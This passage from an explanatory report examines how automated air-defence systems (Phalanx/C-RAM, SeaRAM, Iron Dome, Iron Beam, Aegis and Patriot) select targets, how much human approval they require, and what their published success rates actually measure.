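Each SeaRAM missile carries its own seeker and steers itself to the target, so the system doesn't need closed-loop spotting. Kunstmann writes that SeaRAM has a longer range than the Phalanx gun but doesn't give a distance. A Chinese weapon that adds similar small missiles to the Type 730 gun can reportedly hit targets between 2 and 8 kilometres away. Against a missile flying at 300 m/s, a first interception at 8 kilometres would come about 22 seconds earlier than one at 1.5 kilometres, which may leave time for a second shot. SeaRAM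 uses the Phalanx radar and camera, so its crew can probably also choose between automatic fire and firing on order.

### The same gun on land

C-RAM began in 2004, when General Peter Schoomaker, then the US Army's chief of staff, asked for better protection for troops in Iraq against mortars and rockets. The first two systems arrived there in May 2005. The army put Phalanx on a trailer with a generator and had to change the ammunition, the tests for identifying a target and the way the gun gets permission to fire.

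A naval bullet that misses can fly 5.5 kilometres and normally falls into the sea, but around Baghdad it would have fallen on people. C-RAM therefore fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air when their tracer, the burning compound that makes them visible, burns out. Rounds that miss should then reach the ground only as fragments.

Mortar bombs are in one respect easier targets than missiles. They cannot turn, so the computer can work out a bomb's whole path from the first part of its flight. The gun needs this prediction because one type of C-RAM round takes 3.69 seconds to reach a mortar bomb 2,000 metres away, so the gun has to aim at where the bomb will be almost four seconds later. Captain John Williams, who trained C-RAM crews, compared hitting mortar bombs to hitting a slowly pitched baseball and rockets to a fast pitch.

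On a ship, the computer's second test is whether the object could hit the ship. On land, the forecast changes this test. The gun's radar moves on to precise tracking only for rounds that threaten the protected area, according to the U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022). The manual also describes other radars in the network. One, the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, scans in all directions out to about 7.5 kilometres and estimates where a round came from and where it will land.

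The air above a base is much busier than the air just around a warship. Helicopters and transport aircraft take off and land within the gun's range, and the gun has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, although Sentinel, another radar in the network, has one.

People are also more directly involved in the firing. As two articles from the army base at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, describe it, C-RAM works with a human in the loop. According to *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009), soldiers in an "engagement operations cell" watch the airspace on a radar screen and give permission to fire. The sailors at the gun, who trained at the base, then make a last check that the target is not a friendly aircraft. In *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012), a human operator also confirms the target.

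Other accounts are less clear. The field manual says the gun has "autonomous target detection and engagement", but also that the command system sends it engagement commands. The first statement seems to describe what the gun can do and the second how the army normally connects it, although the manual does not say that a person issues each command. NavWeaps wrote in 2007 that C-RAM itself authorises the gun to fire. The army articles are better evidence because they come from the unit that trained the crews, but neither says whether crews under heavy attack could let the guns fire automatically. U.S. Air Force doctrine, which lists Phalanx as an example of tactical air defence, says that commanders may delegate to the tactical level the authority to set standing rules for firing, so practice may have varied between bases.

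The crew usually has time for a quick approval. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar bomb fired at 45 degrees at a target 3 kilometres away is in the air for about 25 seconds. Subtracting the time the radar needs to find it and the bullets need to reach it leaves the crew perhaps ten seconds. That is enough to check a screen for friendly aircraft, which was the main job of the people in Brabenec's account. They relied on the computer to recognise the mortar bomb.

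C-RAM has seen far more action than the naval guns. By 2008 its maker, Raytheon, credited it with defeating 105 attacks. This shows that the gun can hit mortar bombs and rockets, but Raytheon did not say how many it had missed, so we can't tell how reliable it was. In August 2021 a C-RAM fired at a rocket aimed at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal. CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Video Gallery* shows that the army was still training with C-RAM in August 2025.

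### Trials at sea

Most of what outsiders know about Phalanx's performance comes from trials. Tests of a prototype on the destroyer USS *King* in 1973 showed that the design needed more work. In 1975 the navy put another on an old destroyer, the *Alfred A. Cunningham*, and fired several kinds of missile at the ship. According to NavWeaps, the gun destroyed all of them before they reached it. In 1977, on USS *Bigelow*, a third gun picked out small missile-like targets against a background of nearby islands under heavy jamming, and exceeded the navy's requirements for reliability.

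The Falklands War of 1982 raised new doubts, because French-made Exocet missiles hit several British ships. From November 1983 the navy spent a year testing Phalanx on another old destroyer, the *Stoddard*, against many kinds of target, some with live warheads. Further tests of Block 1 on the same ship ran from 1985 to early 1990. The navy used the results to redesign the gun, and one of the main changes made it better at hitting missiles that dive or turn sharply.

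Firing real missiles at a real ship is a demanding test, so the clean result on the *Cunningham* is some evidence that the gun works. But NavWeaps doesn't give the number of missiles, their speeds or how many came at once, and it gives no score for the *Stoddard*. The trial crews also knew that an attack was coming and had the gun switched on and in good working order.

A navy database put the availability of Phalanx at between 72 and 81 per cent for 1997 to 1999, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the guns could not have fired at any given moment. These figures must mostly describe guns older than Block 1B, the version to which the website NavWeaps attributes them, because Block 1B was still under evaluation in 1999. NavWeaps also reports growing doubt about whether a 20-millimetre gun is powerful enough against modern missiles.

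### The *Gravely* and after

For more than forty years after Phalanx entered service, the best-known cases of the gun firing outside trials were mistakes, such as the *Yugiri* shootdown and a burst that hit the battleship USS *Missouri* in 1991. Its first publicly confirmed success against a hostile missile seems to have come in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer USS *Gravely* had shot down an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement at about 11.30 that night. CENTCOM did not name the weapon used, but a senior defence official then confirmed to Navy Times that it was Phalanx and that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* called this the gun's first use in that conflict.

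The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* called the news "very unsettling", but the distance by itself does not show a fault in the gun. Phalanx has an effective range of 1,490 metres, so it will normally destroy a missile within a nautical mile (1,852 metres) of the ship. At that distance, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second is about six seconds away. The missile's getting past the destroyer's longer-range missiles and 5-inch gun does need explaining, but the official declined to say how it happened. Jan van Tol, a retired navy captain, suggested to Navy Times that the missile may have flown so low that the ship saw it late, and said that the Houthi weapons did not seem to be very advanced.

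It is also unclear whether the gun fired in automatic mode or on an operator's order, so the case does not show how much a person contributed. Raytheon confirmed the interception in May 2025. Army Recognition's *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System Proves Critical Efficiency in Shielding U.S. Warships* reported this confirmation but dated the interception to January 2025. The article has the day and month right but the year wrong, and it refers to the same interception, not a second one.

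Ships have had other close calls since, but these don't clearly add to Phalanx's record. In June 2025 two attack drones came within a mile of the destroyer USS *Thomas Hudner* while it was helping to defend Israel. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel*, a missile destroyed the first. The second was too close for missiles, and the ship's 5-inch gun hit it a few hundred feet away with the third shot.

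The fighting with Iran in 2026 produced many more attacks. CENTCOM (2026) reported that Iranian missiles, drones and small boats attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May and hit none of them. Pulse Nigeria's *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships* credits Phalanx guns with part of the defence, but no official account confirms this. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) gives those figures for USS *Spruance* on a deployment that included combat between February and August. In September CENTCOM said that every attempt by Iran's Revolutionary Guards against American warships had failed. Such totals show that the defences as a whole held, but not which weapon stopped each attack.

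Phalanx rarely fires because ships usually use other weapons first. When cruise missiles were fired at USS *Mason* off Yemen in October 2016, the ship launched three interceptors, according to CSIS's *USS Mason Launches Three Interceptors to Defend Against Yemen Cruise Missile Attack*. One of the cruise missiles fell into the sea without being hit, and an interceptor may have destroyed another.

The makers had built about 900 Phalanx guns by 2007, but officials still appear to have publicly confirmed only one case of a Phalanx shooting down a hostile missile, aboard the *Gravely*. One success is very weak evidence of how often the gun would work, because even a gun that stopped only one missile in twenty could stop the first one it faced.

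## How Iron Dome chooses which rockets to intercept

An Iron Dome battery predicts where each rocket will come down, and normally launches an interceptor only if the rocket is heading for something worth defending. It needs this prediction because it protects up to 150 square kilometres, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, and many of the rockets fired at Israel land in fields. Phalanx, by contrast, protects one ship, so it can treat almost any fast object coming towards it as a threat.

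This rule began as a way to save money. Dan Raviv's article *Inside the Iron Dome* (Moment, 2018) draws on the recollections of Chanoch Levin, who led the project at the Israeli arms company Rafael. Israel's defence minister, Amir Peretz, wanted each interception to cost less than $100,000, when Israeli air-to-air missiles cost about $1 million each. The army had noticed that only about a quarter of the rockets from Gaza landed where they could hurt anyone, so Levin's team decided not to shoot at the rest.

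### From launch to explosion

The battery's radar detects a rocket soon after launch and measures its position repeatedly as it climbs. An unguided rocket can't steer, so the first part of its path after the motor burns out shows roughly where it will land. The control centre fits a curve to the radar measurements, extends it to the ground and compares the predicted landing point with a map of defended areas.

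People decide which areas Iron Dome protects. In Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers* (2017), Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then head of Israel's air defences, said the army could not protect everything in a war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. He said it would give dense cities and important sites priority over open country. Whether a rocket counts as a threat can therefore depend on a commander's decision as well as the rocket's path.

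If the rocket threatens a defended area, the software plans an interception. A battery has three or four launchers, which can stand some distance apart, each with up to 20 Tamir interceptors. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes software that compares more than 800 possible interceptions for each target within a few seconds, matching interceptors and launchers to targets. The software looks for an interception that destroys the rocket outside the protected area, keeps out of no-fire zones and avoids friendly aircraft.

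The radar guides the Tamir for the first part of its flight, and the interceptor's own seeker takes over near the target. The Tamir explodes close to the rocket and sprays it with fragments, so it does not need a direct hit, but the timing has to be precise. If the two approach each other at a combined 1,000 metres per second, an explosion two milliseconds late is two metres out of place, which may be enough to send the fragments into the rocket's tail and leave the warhead in its nose intact. Levin gave this timing problem to a married couple on his team who specialised in algorithms.

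### How tracking improves the prediction

The prediction of where a rocket will land improves quickly, as a simplified example shows. Without air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees over flat ground would have a range of v²/g, where v is its speed when the motor stops and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To fly 10 kilometres, it would need a speed of 313 metres per second and would stay in the air for 45 seconds.

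Suppose the radar starts tracking five seconds after launch and measures the rocket's position ten times a second, with a typical error of 20 metres in every direction. (All these radar figures are invented.) The computer knows the effect of gravity, so it can subtract it and fit a straight line to what remains. The typical error in the estimated speed is then

speed error ≈ 3.5 × e / (t √n)

where e is the error of a single measurement, t is the tracking time and n is the number of measurements. The error in the landing point, along the direction of flight, is about 1.4 times the speed error multiplied by the time from the middle of the tracking period to impact. The factor of 1.4 appears because a mistake about the rocket's upward speed also changes how long it will stay in the air.

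In this example, the edge of a town is 500 metres beyond the predicted landing point. The table gives the area of an ellipse that has an 86 per cent chance of containing the true landing point.

| Tracking time | Typical error along the flight path | Predicted impact area | Chance that the rocket reaches the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,230 m | 13 km² | 34% |
| 2 s | 430 m | 1.6 km² | 12% |
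| 5 s | 105 m | 0.1 km² | almost none |
| 10 s | 35 m | 0.01 km² | almost none |

After one second of tracking, the battery would have to treat this rocket as a threat, but after five it could let the rocket fall. The error drops so fast because longer tracking gives the computer more measurements and spreads them over a longer stretch of the path.

Real rockets are less predictable because home-made ones wobble and the computer can only estimate how wind and air resistance will change a rocket's path. If these effects add a typical error of 200 metres, the chance of a hit on the town after five seconds of tracking is about 1 per cent instead of almost zero. Longer tracking then helps mainly because the wind has less time left to change the path.

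The longer a battery tracks a rocket before firing, the less time the interceptor has to reach it. Suppose tracking begins five seconds after the rocket is launched, and a Tamir takes 10 seconds to reach its target and must meet it at least five seconds before impact. All but 20 seconds of the rocket's flight is then available for tracking and deciding. A rocket fired from 10 kilometres away flies for 45 seconds, which leaves 25. One fired from 40 kilometres away, about the distance from Gaza to Ashdod, flies for 90 seconds and leaves 70. But a rocket fired from 4 kilometres away, the shortest range Iron Dome is designed for, flies for 29 seconds and leaves nine. If the battery spends five of those on tracking, it has four left to decide whether to intercept.

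### Interceptors saved and wasted

In the 2014 Gaza war, armed groups fired about 4,500 rockets and mortar bombs at Israel, about 800 of which threatened populated areas, according to CSIS. CSIS puts the recent cost of a Tamir interceptor at $40,000 to $50,000. At $50,000 each, firing one interceptor at each of those 800 would cost $40 million, compared with $225 million for all 4,500.

Selection also keeps launchers from running out of interceptors. A battery with four full launchers has 80 interceptors. If 100 rockets arrive together and a quarter of them threaten the defended area, the battery needs 25 interceptors, or 50 if it fires two at each rocket. Without selection, it would run out before firing once at every rocket.

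The advantage of intercepting only threatening rockets shrinks as attackers aim better. About 18 per cent of the rockets in 2014 were threatening, but the figures for May 2021 suggest about 37 per cent. Attackers can also fire more rockets at once. In a mathematical model of Iron Dome by Michael Armstrong of Brock University, summarised by INFORMS (2014), Israeli losses rise slowly as salvoes get bigger and then climb steeply. That steep increase is larger when the batteries perform better.

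The system can also choose wrongly. A rocket that the computer wrongly classifies as harmless may hit a house. In The National Interest's *Iron Dome* (2018), Armstrong described two cases of mistaken firing. In 2016, a battery fired at mortar shells falling outside Israel. In March 2018, another launched ten interceptors at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas exercise, wasting about half a million dollars. Two incidents in 2021 involved an Israeli drone and an Israeli F-15.

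### Who approves the launch?

Accounts of the crew's role contradict each other. According to Moment, Levin's team automated the decision to fire because there would be less than 15 seconds to decide about a short-range rocket. Five soldiers would monitor the system from a trailer but would have no time to press a "Fire!" button, so on this account they are on the loop at most.

In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, Lieutenant "O", an Iron Dome commander responsible for the Haifa region in the war that began in October 2023, described deciding which targets to engage and giving the crew approval to fire. O sometimes had only three to five seconds to decide, but sometimes had much longer, and once had time to ask a more senior officer for permission to shoot down a drone.

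In February 2017, four rockets were fired from the Sinai Peninsula at the resort of Eilat. Lieutenant Dima Kisilov told Ynetnews that within 14 seconds he checked that the objects were not birds, asked a technician whose screen showed slightly different data, and ordered the interception. When the interviewer asked whether the system did this for him, he replied that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot".

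Defense Update supports the officers, describing a system with a human in the loop. It says the software proposes a plan and asks the operator for permission, and the interceptors launch as soon as the operator agrees. The operator can also choose another suggested plan or order the system to use a particular launcher.

Even accounts from within Rafael disagree. A company statement in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Rafael’s President and CEO* (2021) describes the first combat interception, on 7 April 2011. The computer showed that the rocket would land in Ashkelon, and "the crew decided to launch an interceptor". Levin, who ran the project for Rafael, described the same system that entered combat that day.

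The evidence that people approve at least some launches is strong, because it comes from two officers who did the job, a description of the software, and the manufacturer. Levin's account may describe an automatic mode for the shortest warnings or the designers' original plan, or it may be exaggerated. The timings do not conflict. In the example above, four seconds remained after tracking a rocket fired from 4 kilometres away, close to O's shortest cases, and more than a minute remained for one fired from 40 kilometres away.

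Official publications do not settle whether Iron Dome has an automatic mode. *Clear Skies Ahead* (2017), the Israeli military's profile of a battery, describes the commander following the interceptor to its target but doesn't mention modes or approval. Rafael's statement describes the crew's decision only for the first interception. Neither rules out automatic fire during a heavy barrage. The officers were still serving when they gave their interviews, and the newspapers were interested in their personal stories, so they had little reason to dwell on what the computer did without them.

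Having three to five seconds to approve an interception also gives the officer only limited control. Nobody can work out a trajectory in that time, so the officer has to accept the computer's predicted landing point. But the officer can use information the radar doesn't provide. Kisilov, for example, had to judge whether a rocket was aimed at Israel or was part of the fighting inside Sinai.

### What "90 per cent" measures

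Israel usually gives Iron Dome's success rate as about 90 per cent. In *Israel's Air and Missile Defense During the 2014 Gaza War* (2015), Uzi Rubin, who founded the government organisation that runs Israel's missile defence programmes, defines the rate as the number of rockets destroyed divided by the number that should have been destroyed. The rate excludes rockets that the battery correctly ignores.

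| Fighting | Launched | Judged threatening | Shot down | Share of threatening | Share of all launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2014 | about 4,500 | about 800 | 735 | 92% | 16% |
| May 2019 | 690 | about 280 | 240 | 86% | 35% |
| May 2021 | about 4,070 | 1,500 | 1,428 | 95% | 35% |

The 2019 figures come from Janes (2019), and the number of threatening rockets is calculated from the Israeli military's rate. The 2021 launch count comes from Janes and covers the first ten days. CSIS gives the other 2021 figures and notes that officials claimed only 90 per cent.

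The share of all launched rockets that Iron Dome intercepted is a poor measure of how well the interceptor works, because the battery deliberately did not fire at most of the others. The share of threatening rockets intercepted is more useful, but it depends on Israel's own count of which rockets were threatening. Official figures vary even for a single war. For 2014, Janes reported 692 interceptions and a rate of 86 per cent, while INFORMS gave the military's claim as 83 per cent.

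Rubin reports that 244 rockets and mortar bombs landed in urban areas in 2014. Counting these alongside the 735 interceptions, Iron Dome stopped 75 per cent of everything that hit or would have hit a built-up area. This figure measures how well Israeli towns as a whole were protected, while the 92 per cent figure measures how well the batteries did at the task they were given. The difference comes largely from places that no battery was protecting, and perhaps from mortar bombs, which Iron Dome did not engage at ranges under 4 kilometres.

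Rubin acknowledges that nobody can confirm the national interception rate from open sources, so he looked at individual cities. Around Tel Aviv, Iron Dome intercepted 66 rockets and three landed in residential areas (96 per cent intercepted). In Ashdod it intercepted 170 and 15 got through (92 per cent). Rubin thinks Tel Aviv did better because its batteries fired two interceptors at each rocket instead of one. The numbers don't really support this. If one interceptor works 92 per cent of the time and failures are independent, two should stop more than 99 per cent of rockets, and on average fewer than one of Tel Aviv's 69 should have got through. The small difference between the cities could be chance, or the same problem may often defeat both interceptors.

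Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the official success rate. *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated* (Tucker, 2014) reported that he thought the claim was tantamount to fraud. He and Richard Lloyd, a warhead expert, studied videos of interceptions and concluded that most interceptors approached their targets at angles from which they could not destroy them. Some critics estimated the true rate at 30 to 40 per cent, and others at less than 10. *Iron Dome ineffective says MIT scientist* (JTA, 2014) reported that Postol attributed the low casualties to Israel's good shelters and early warnings, and to the small size of Hamas's rockets.

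Israel's Institute for National Security Studies had already dismissed Postol's earlier criticism as "dubious research without access to credible data". That reply would have been stronger if Israel had published the data. Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome* (2016) disputed what Postol could infer from the angle and frame rate of the videos. Armstrong also thought the public videos were too poor to show whether an interceptor had destroyed a warhead, which weakens Postol's method but also means that a flash in the sky doesn't prove an interception succeeded.

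Rubin's city figures are better evidence against the lowest estimates. If fewer than 10 per cent of the 170 interceptions over Ashdod had worked, more than 150 live warheads would have continued towards the areas the battery was defending. Local reports recorded 15 hits in residential areas. The figures do not prove a rate of 92 per cent, because some of the 170 rockets may have been heading for open ground, and a damaged rocket may fall short with its warhead intact. But these errors would have to be enormous for the true rate to be below 10 per cent.

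Supporters of Iron Dome also compare property damage between wars. In The National Interest, Armstrong gives 6.7 insurance claims per rocket in the 2006 Lebanon war, before Iron Dome existed, and only 1.2 in 2014. But the figure had already fallen to 2.4 in the Gaza war of 2008–2009, also before Iron Dome. Part of the reason is that many rockets from Gaza had smaller warheads than Hezbollah's. Armstrong adjusted for this by calculating the number of claims per 20 kilograms of warhead:

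| War | Iron Dome in use | Claims per rocket | Claims per 20 kg of warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 2006 | no | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Gaza, 2008–2009 | no | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Gaza, 2012 | yes | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Gaza, 2014 | yes | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The adjusted figures show almost no benefit in 2012 and a large one in 2014. Armstrong estimated that Iron Dome stopped 59 to 75 per cent of all threatening rockets in 2014, including those aimed at undefended places, and found the official figure of 92 per cent plausible for defended areas. For 2012 he estimated less than 32 per cent, although Israel had claimed about 85 per cent. His results suggest that the critics were partly right about 2012 and mostly wrong about 2014. He also estimated that interceptors saved only three to six lives in 2014, which fits Postol's point that shelters and warnings prevented many deaths.

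### The wars since October 2023

Israel has published much less about Iron Dome's performance in the recent wars. The Jerusalem Post reported that by mid-January 2024 the Israeli military had counted about 9,000 rockets fired from Gaza, 2,000 of which fell short. Lieutenant O and other officers put the interception rate at around 90 per cent but did not give the number of threatening rockets.

Iron Dome's hardest test came on the morning of 7 October 2023. Lieutenant "N", who commanded a battery near Gaza, described about 3,000 rockets in four hours, or one every five seconds on average. If 25 to 40 per cent of them were threatening, a 90 per cent success rate would still have let 75 to 120 through. Moshe Patel, who heads Israel's missile defence organisation, said in CSIS's *Israel’s Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* that he was satisfied with how the systems performed that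 day. N's battery did not run out of interceptors, but three soldiers from her battalion were killed on the way to fetch more. She did not say whether officers still approved every launch at that pace.

Hezbollah also got around Iron Dome by sometimes firing anti-tank missiles, which are harder to intercept because they fly lower than rockets and follow a different kind of path.

The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* (June 2026) credits Iron Dome with intercepting "thousands of rockets and air-breathing threats" during the war. Air-breathing threats include drones and cruise missiles. The publication gives neither an interception rate nor the number of targets, so readers can't use it to check whether the system did better or worse than in 2014. Results against Iran's ballistic missiles wouldn't show this either, because Israel has other systems for those,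 such as Arrow.

### Iron Beam

Iron Beam is a laser that Rafael developed to work alongside Iron Dome. It heats targets up to about 10 kilometres away until they break up or their warheads explode. Israel received the first system in December 2025, and some accounts say it entered service then. But Zomer reported on 9 August 2026 that it was still not operational (*Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*). i24NEWS attributed the delay to technical adjustments (*Israel’s Iron beam has arrived*, 2026). The laser that shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in late 2024 was a smaller one.

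The system's main attraction is its low cost per shot. Each shot uses a few dollars' worth of electricity and costs about $2,000 by an estimate that includes other expenses, compared with at least $40,000 for a Tamir interceptor. The system itself is expensive, so the saving depends on how often it fires. Another advantage is that it doesn't run out of interceptors.

The laser's light reaches a rocket almost instantly, which saves the 10 seconds of interceptor flight in the earlier example, but the beam has to stay on one spot for several seconds. If that takes five seconds and turning to the next target takes one, a single beam can destroy two rockets in 15 seconds, whereas an Iron Dome battery can have many interceptors in the air at once. Choosing targets therefore still matters with a laser, because while the beam is on a rocket bound for a field, another may reach a town.

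Cloud, rain, smoke and dust weaken a laser beam. Slow drones with delicate parts are easier targets than fast rockets, which may also spin and spread the heat around their casing. Interceptor missiles will still have to deal with large barrages and attacks in bad weather.

Israel is combining Iron Dome with a laser, Iron Beam. Greenberg (2026), in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses*, described the combination as a defence against large swarms of drones or missiles. The Israel Ministry of Defense said that in the tests the laser worked through Iron Dome's existing control centre. The ministry did not explain who would choose between a missile and the laser, or whether an operator would approve each use of the beam. In a later report, *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*, The Jerusalem Post expected the laser to play a bigger role by the end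 of 2026.

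## How Aegis and Patriot divide decisions between crew and computer

Iron Dome mostly faces rockets, but an object on an Aegis or Patriot screen may be an airliner. A crew usually has minutes to check an aircraft but may have only seconds to check a missile. No single procedure suits both, so the designers let crews choose how much of an engagement the computer carries out.

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, connects their radars, computers and missile launchers. Patriot is a land system carried on trucks. The army first wanted it to shoot down aircraft, but CSIS's *Patriot* adds ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area until they or their operators find a target) for newer versions. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, counts both among the weapons that can select and engage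 targets by themselves under defined conditions. This is true of only one of the four Aegis settings and one of the two Patriot modes.

### Rules that a ship's captain approves

The fullest public account of the Aegis settings is in *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. His guide was Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS *Ramage*.

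A computer called Command and Decision controls the ship's radar and weapons, and the crew controls the computer through doctrine statements. Each statement is a rule that the computer carries out when a track meets certain conditions, whereas "doctrine" in most military writing means general principles. Months before a voyage, a board of officers and senior sailors studies the mission, the region and the likely enemy, and proposes a set of statements to the captain. A ship bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from a ship bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ.

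Each statement can use one of three automated settings. Without an active statement, the crew works manually.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Directs the engagement and fires | In the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Completes the steps and decides whether to fire | In the loop |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Must still act before a missile launches | In the loop |
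| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Can stop the engagement | On the loop |

Despite its name, Auto SM does not fire automatically. An Aegis ship can also run several settings at the same time, so its mode can depend on the target. For example, a captain might use Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

### One rule and three tracks

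The navy doesn't publish its doctrine statements, so this example is invented. Suppose a captain approves a rule that, under Auto-Special, Aegis will engage any track that moves faster than 200 metres per second, flies below 300 metres, will pass within 2 kilometres of the ship on its current course, and does not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

| Condition | Anti-ship missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter with a broken transponder |
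|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than 200 m/s | Yes (290 m/s) | Yes (250 m/s) | Yes (270 m/s) |
| Below 300 m | Yes (10 m) | No (10,000 m) | Yes (200 m) |
| Will pass within 2 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No IFF reply | Yes | No, it replies | Yes |
| Result | Engage | Leave alone | Engage, wrongly |

The fighter is flying home to an aircraft carrier close to the ship. The ship's equipment is working and the computer has applied the rule exactly, but the captain wrongly predicted that no friendly aircraft would fly low, fast and silent towards the ship.

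Lowering the altitude limit to 50 metres would protect the fighter but delay the response to some missiles. For example, a missile might approach at 100 metres and drop to 10 metres for the last 10 kilometres. A radar antenna 20 metres above the sea could detect it about 60 kilometres away, or 205 seconds before impact at 290 metres per second. Under the stricter rule, the computer could not fire until the missile dropped, about 34 seconds before impact. The crew could still engage it manually before then if someone noticed it.

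Changing the setting is a better remedy. Under Auto SM, the system would follow the same rule to prepare a shot at the fighter, but would then wait. The radar could detect the fighter about 77 kilometres away, more than four and a half minutes before it arrives. That is enough time to call the carrier and ask whether one of its aircraft has lost its transponder. The crew needs Auto-Special only when too many tracks arrive at once for anyone to make that call.

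Galluch's crews divided their statements in the same way, using "non-saturation" doctrine when they had time to examine each track and "saturation" doctrine for attacks that could overwhelm them. He told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But a watch of ten or twelve people may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats, and can then miss a missile coming from another direction. He grouped his saturation statements so that one button would activate them all.

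### The key that blocks every missile

An Aegis crew can test its rules on real air traffic without danger of firing. A hardware control called the Fire Inhibit Switch cuts the electrical path to the weapons unless someone turns a key, which changes a light from red to green. When the ship arrives in a region, the crew activates the rules with the switch on red and watches whether any ordinary traffic meets the conditions. This works well for checking the rules against airline routes and regular patrol flights, but it would be unlikely to reveal the problem with the fighter above, because an aircraft with a broken transponder may not appear during the test.

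Only the captain can activate doctrine, but the captain may delegate this power in written orders to the tactical action officer, who directs combat during a watch. Galluch said he had sailed in the Gulf for months with no doctrine active, because a crew can launch manually or bring up prepared doctrine statements within seconds.

Scharre watched a crew demonstrate the settings on a simulator. A manual engagement took well under a minute from start to launch, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. Under Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key to green. The crew then turned the key back to red. In the last run, they let the computer fire, then pressed a button a few seconds later to destroy its missile in flight.

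These times are probably close to the best a crew can manage, since the sailors knew a target was coming and had only one to deal with. Even so, they may be too slow against a fast missile. The missile in the earlier example, flying at 850 metres per second, would hit 32 seconds after appearing on the horizon. A manual launch that took 40 seconds would come too late, and one that took 20 would leave the interceptor very little time to reach its target.

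The key also makes the label "on the loop" harder to apply. In the demonstration, the officer turned the key from red to green after the target had appeared on the screen. This was in effect an order to fire, so a person approved the shot. If the officer had left the key on green, the computer could have fired at the next track that met the conditions before anyone had looked at it.

### How Patriot sorts its targets

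A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and an engagement control station. The station is a cabin on a truck, and it is the only part of the battery with people in it during a fight. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides the work between two operators. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft.

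The computer first has to work out what kind of object a track represents (the army calls this classification) and whose it is (identification).

The exact classification criteria are secret, but they probably rely on how each type of target flies. A ballistic missile comes down steeply from a great height, faster than any ordinary aircraft, along an arc that a computer can extend to the point of impact. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so it flies towards the battery, often fast and descending. Aircraft are usually slower, and they turn. A fast jet and an anti-radiation missile are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a jet may also be descending towards the radar. In 2003, Patriot misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew shot it down.

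Classification affects how the interceptor engages a target. The U.S. Army's later manual, *Patriot Air Defense System*, describes an interceptor with different fuze settings for aircraft and ballistic missiles. The software chooses the setting according to the mission selected for the interceptor. More importantly, classification can determine whether a person has to approve the launch. Scharre describes a Patriot unit in 2003 that used manual control against anti-radiation missiles and automatic fire against ballistic missiles. In such a unit, misclassifying a target as a ballistic missile can let the system fire without anyone's approval.

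### Points for and against

According to the 1987 manual, which describes Patriot as a weapon against aircraft, the computer identifies each track by scoring it against criteria that the crew or its headquarters entered beforehand. These cover where the track came from, whether it is keeping to a safe corridor, whether it has entered a prohibited zone, how fast it is moving, whether it is jamming radars, and how it answers IFF. Friendly behaviour adds points and suspicious behaviour subtracts them. The computer recalculates the score every few seconds and labels the track a friend, an assumed friend, unknown or hostile.

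The army keeps the real values secret, so the numbers in this example are invented. A track becomes hostile at minus 10. An aircraft appears suddenly at low altitude (minus 4) and crosses a prohibited zone (minus 7), and its total of minus 11 makes it hostile. A civilian or basic military IFF reply, worth 6 points, would have raised its total to minus 5 and kept it unknown. An encrypted military reply, called Mode 4, overrides the points and makes the aircraft a "true friend".

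The label then determines what the computer may do, together with a second setting that applies to the whole area or to particular zones:

| Setting for the area | Friends | Unknown tracks | Hostile tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | No fire | No automatic fire | No automatic fire, but an operator can engage |
| Weapons tight | No fire | No automatic fire | Automatic fire allowed |
| Weapons free | No fire | Automatic fire allowed | Automatic fire allowed |

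In a weapons-tight area, then, the computer must leave the aircraft in the example alone if it sends an IFF reply, but may shoot it down if it doesn't. In a weapons-free area, the computer may shoot it down even if it replies. The manual recommends weapons hold where friendly aircraft refuel or patrol, and the battery defaults to weapons tight if nobody chooses a setting.

### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

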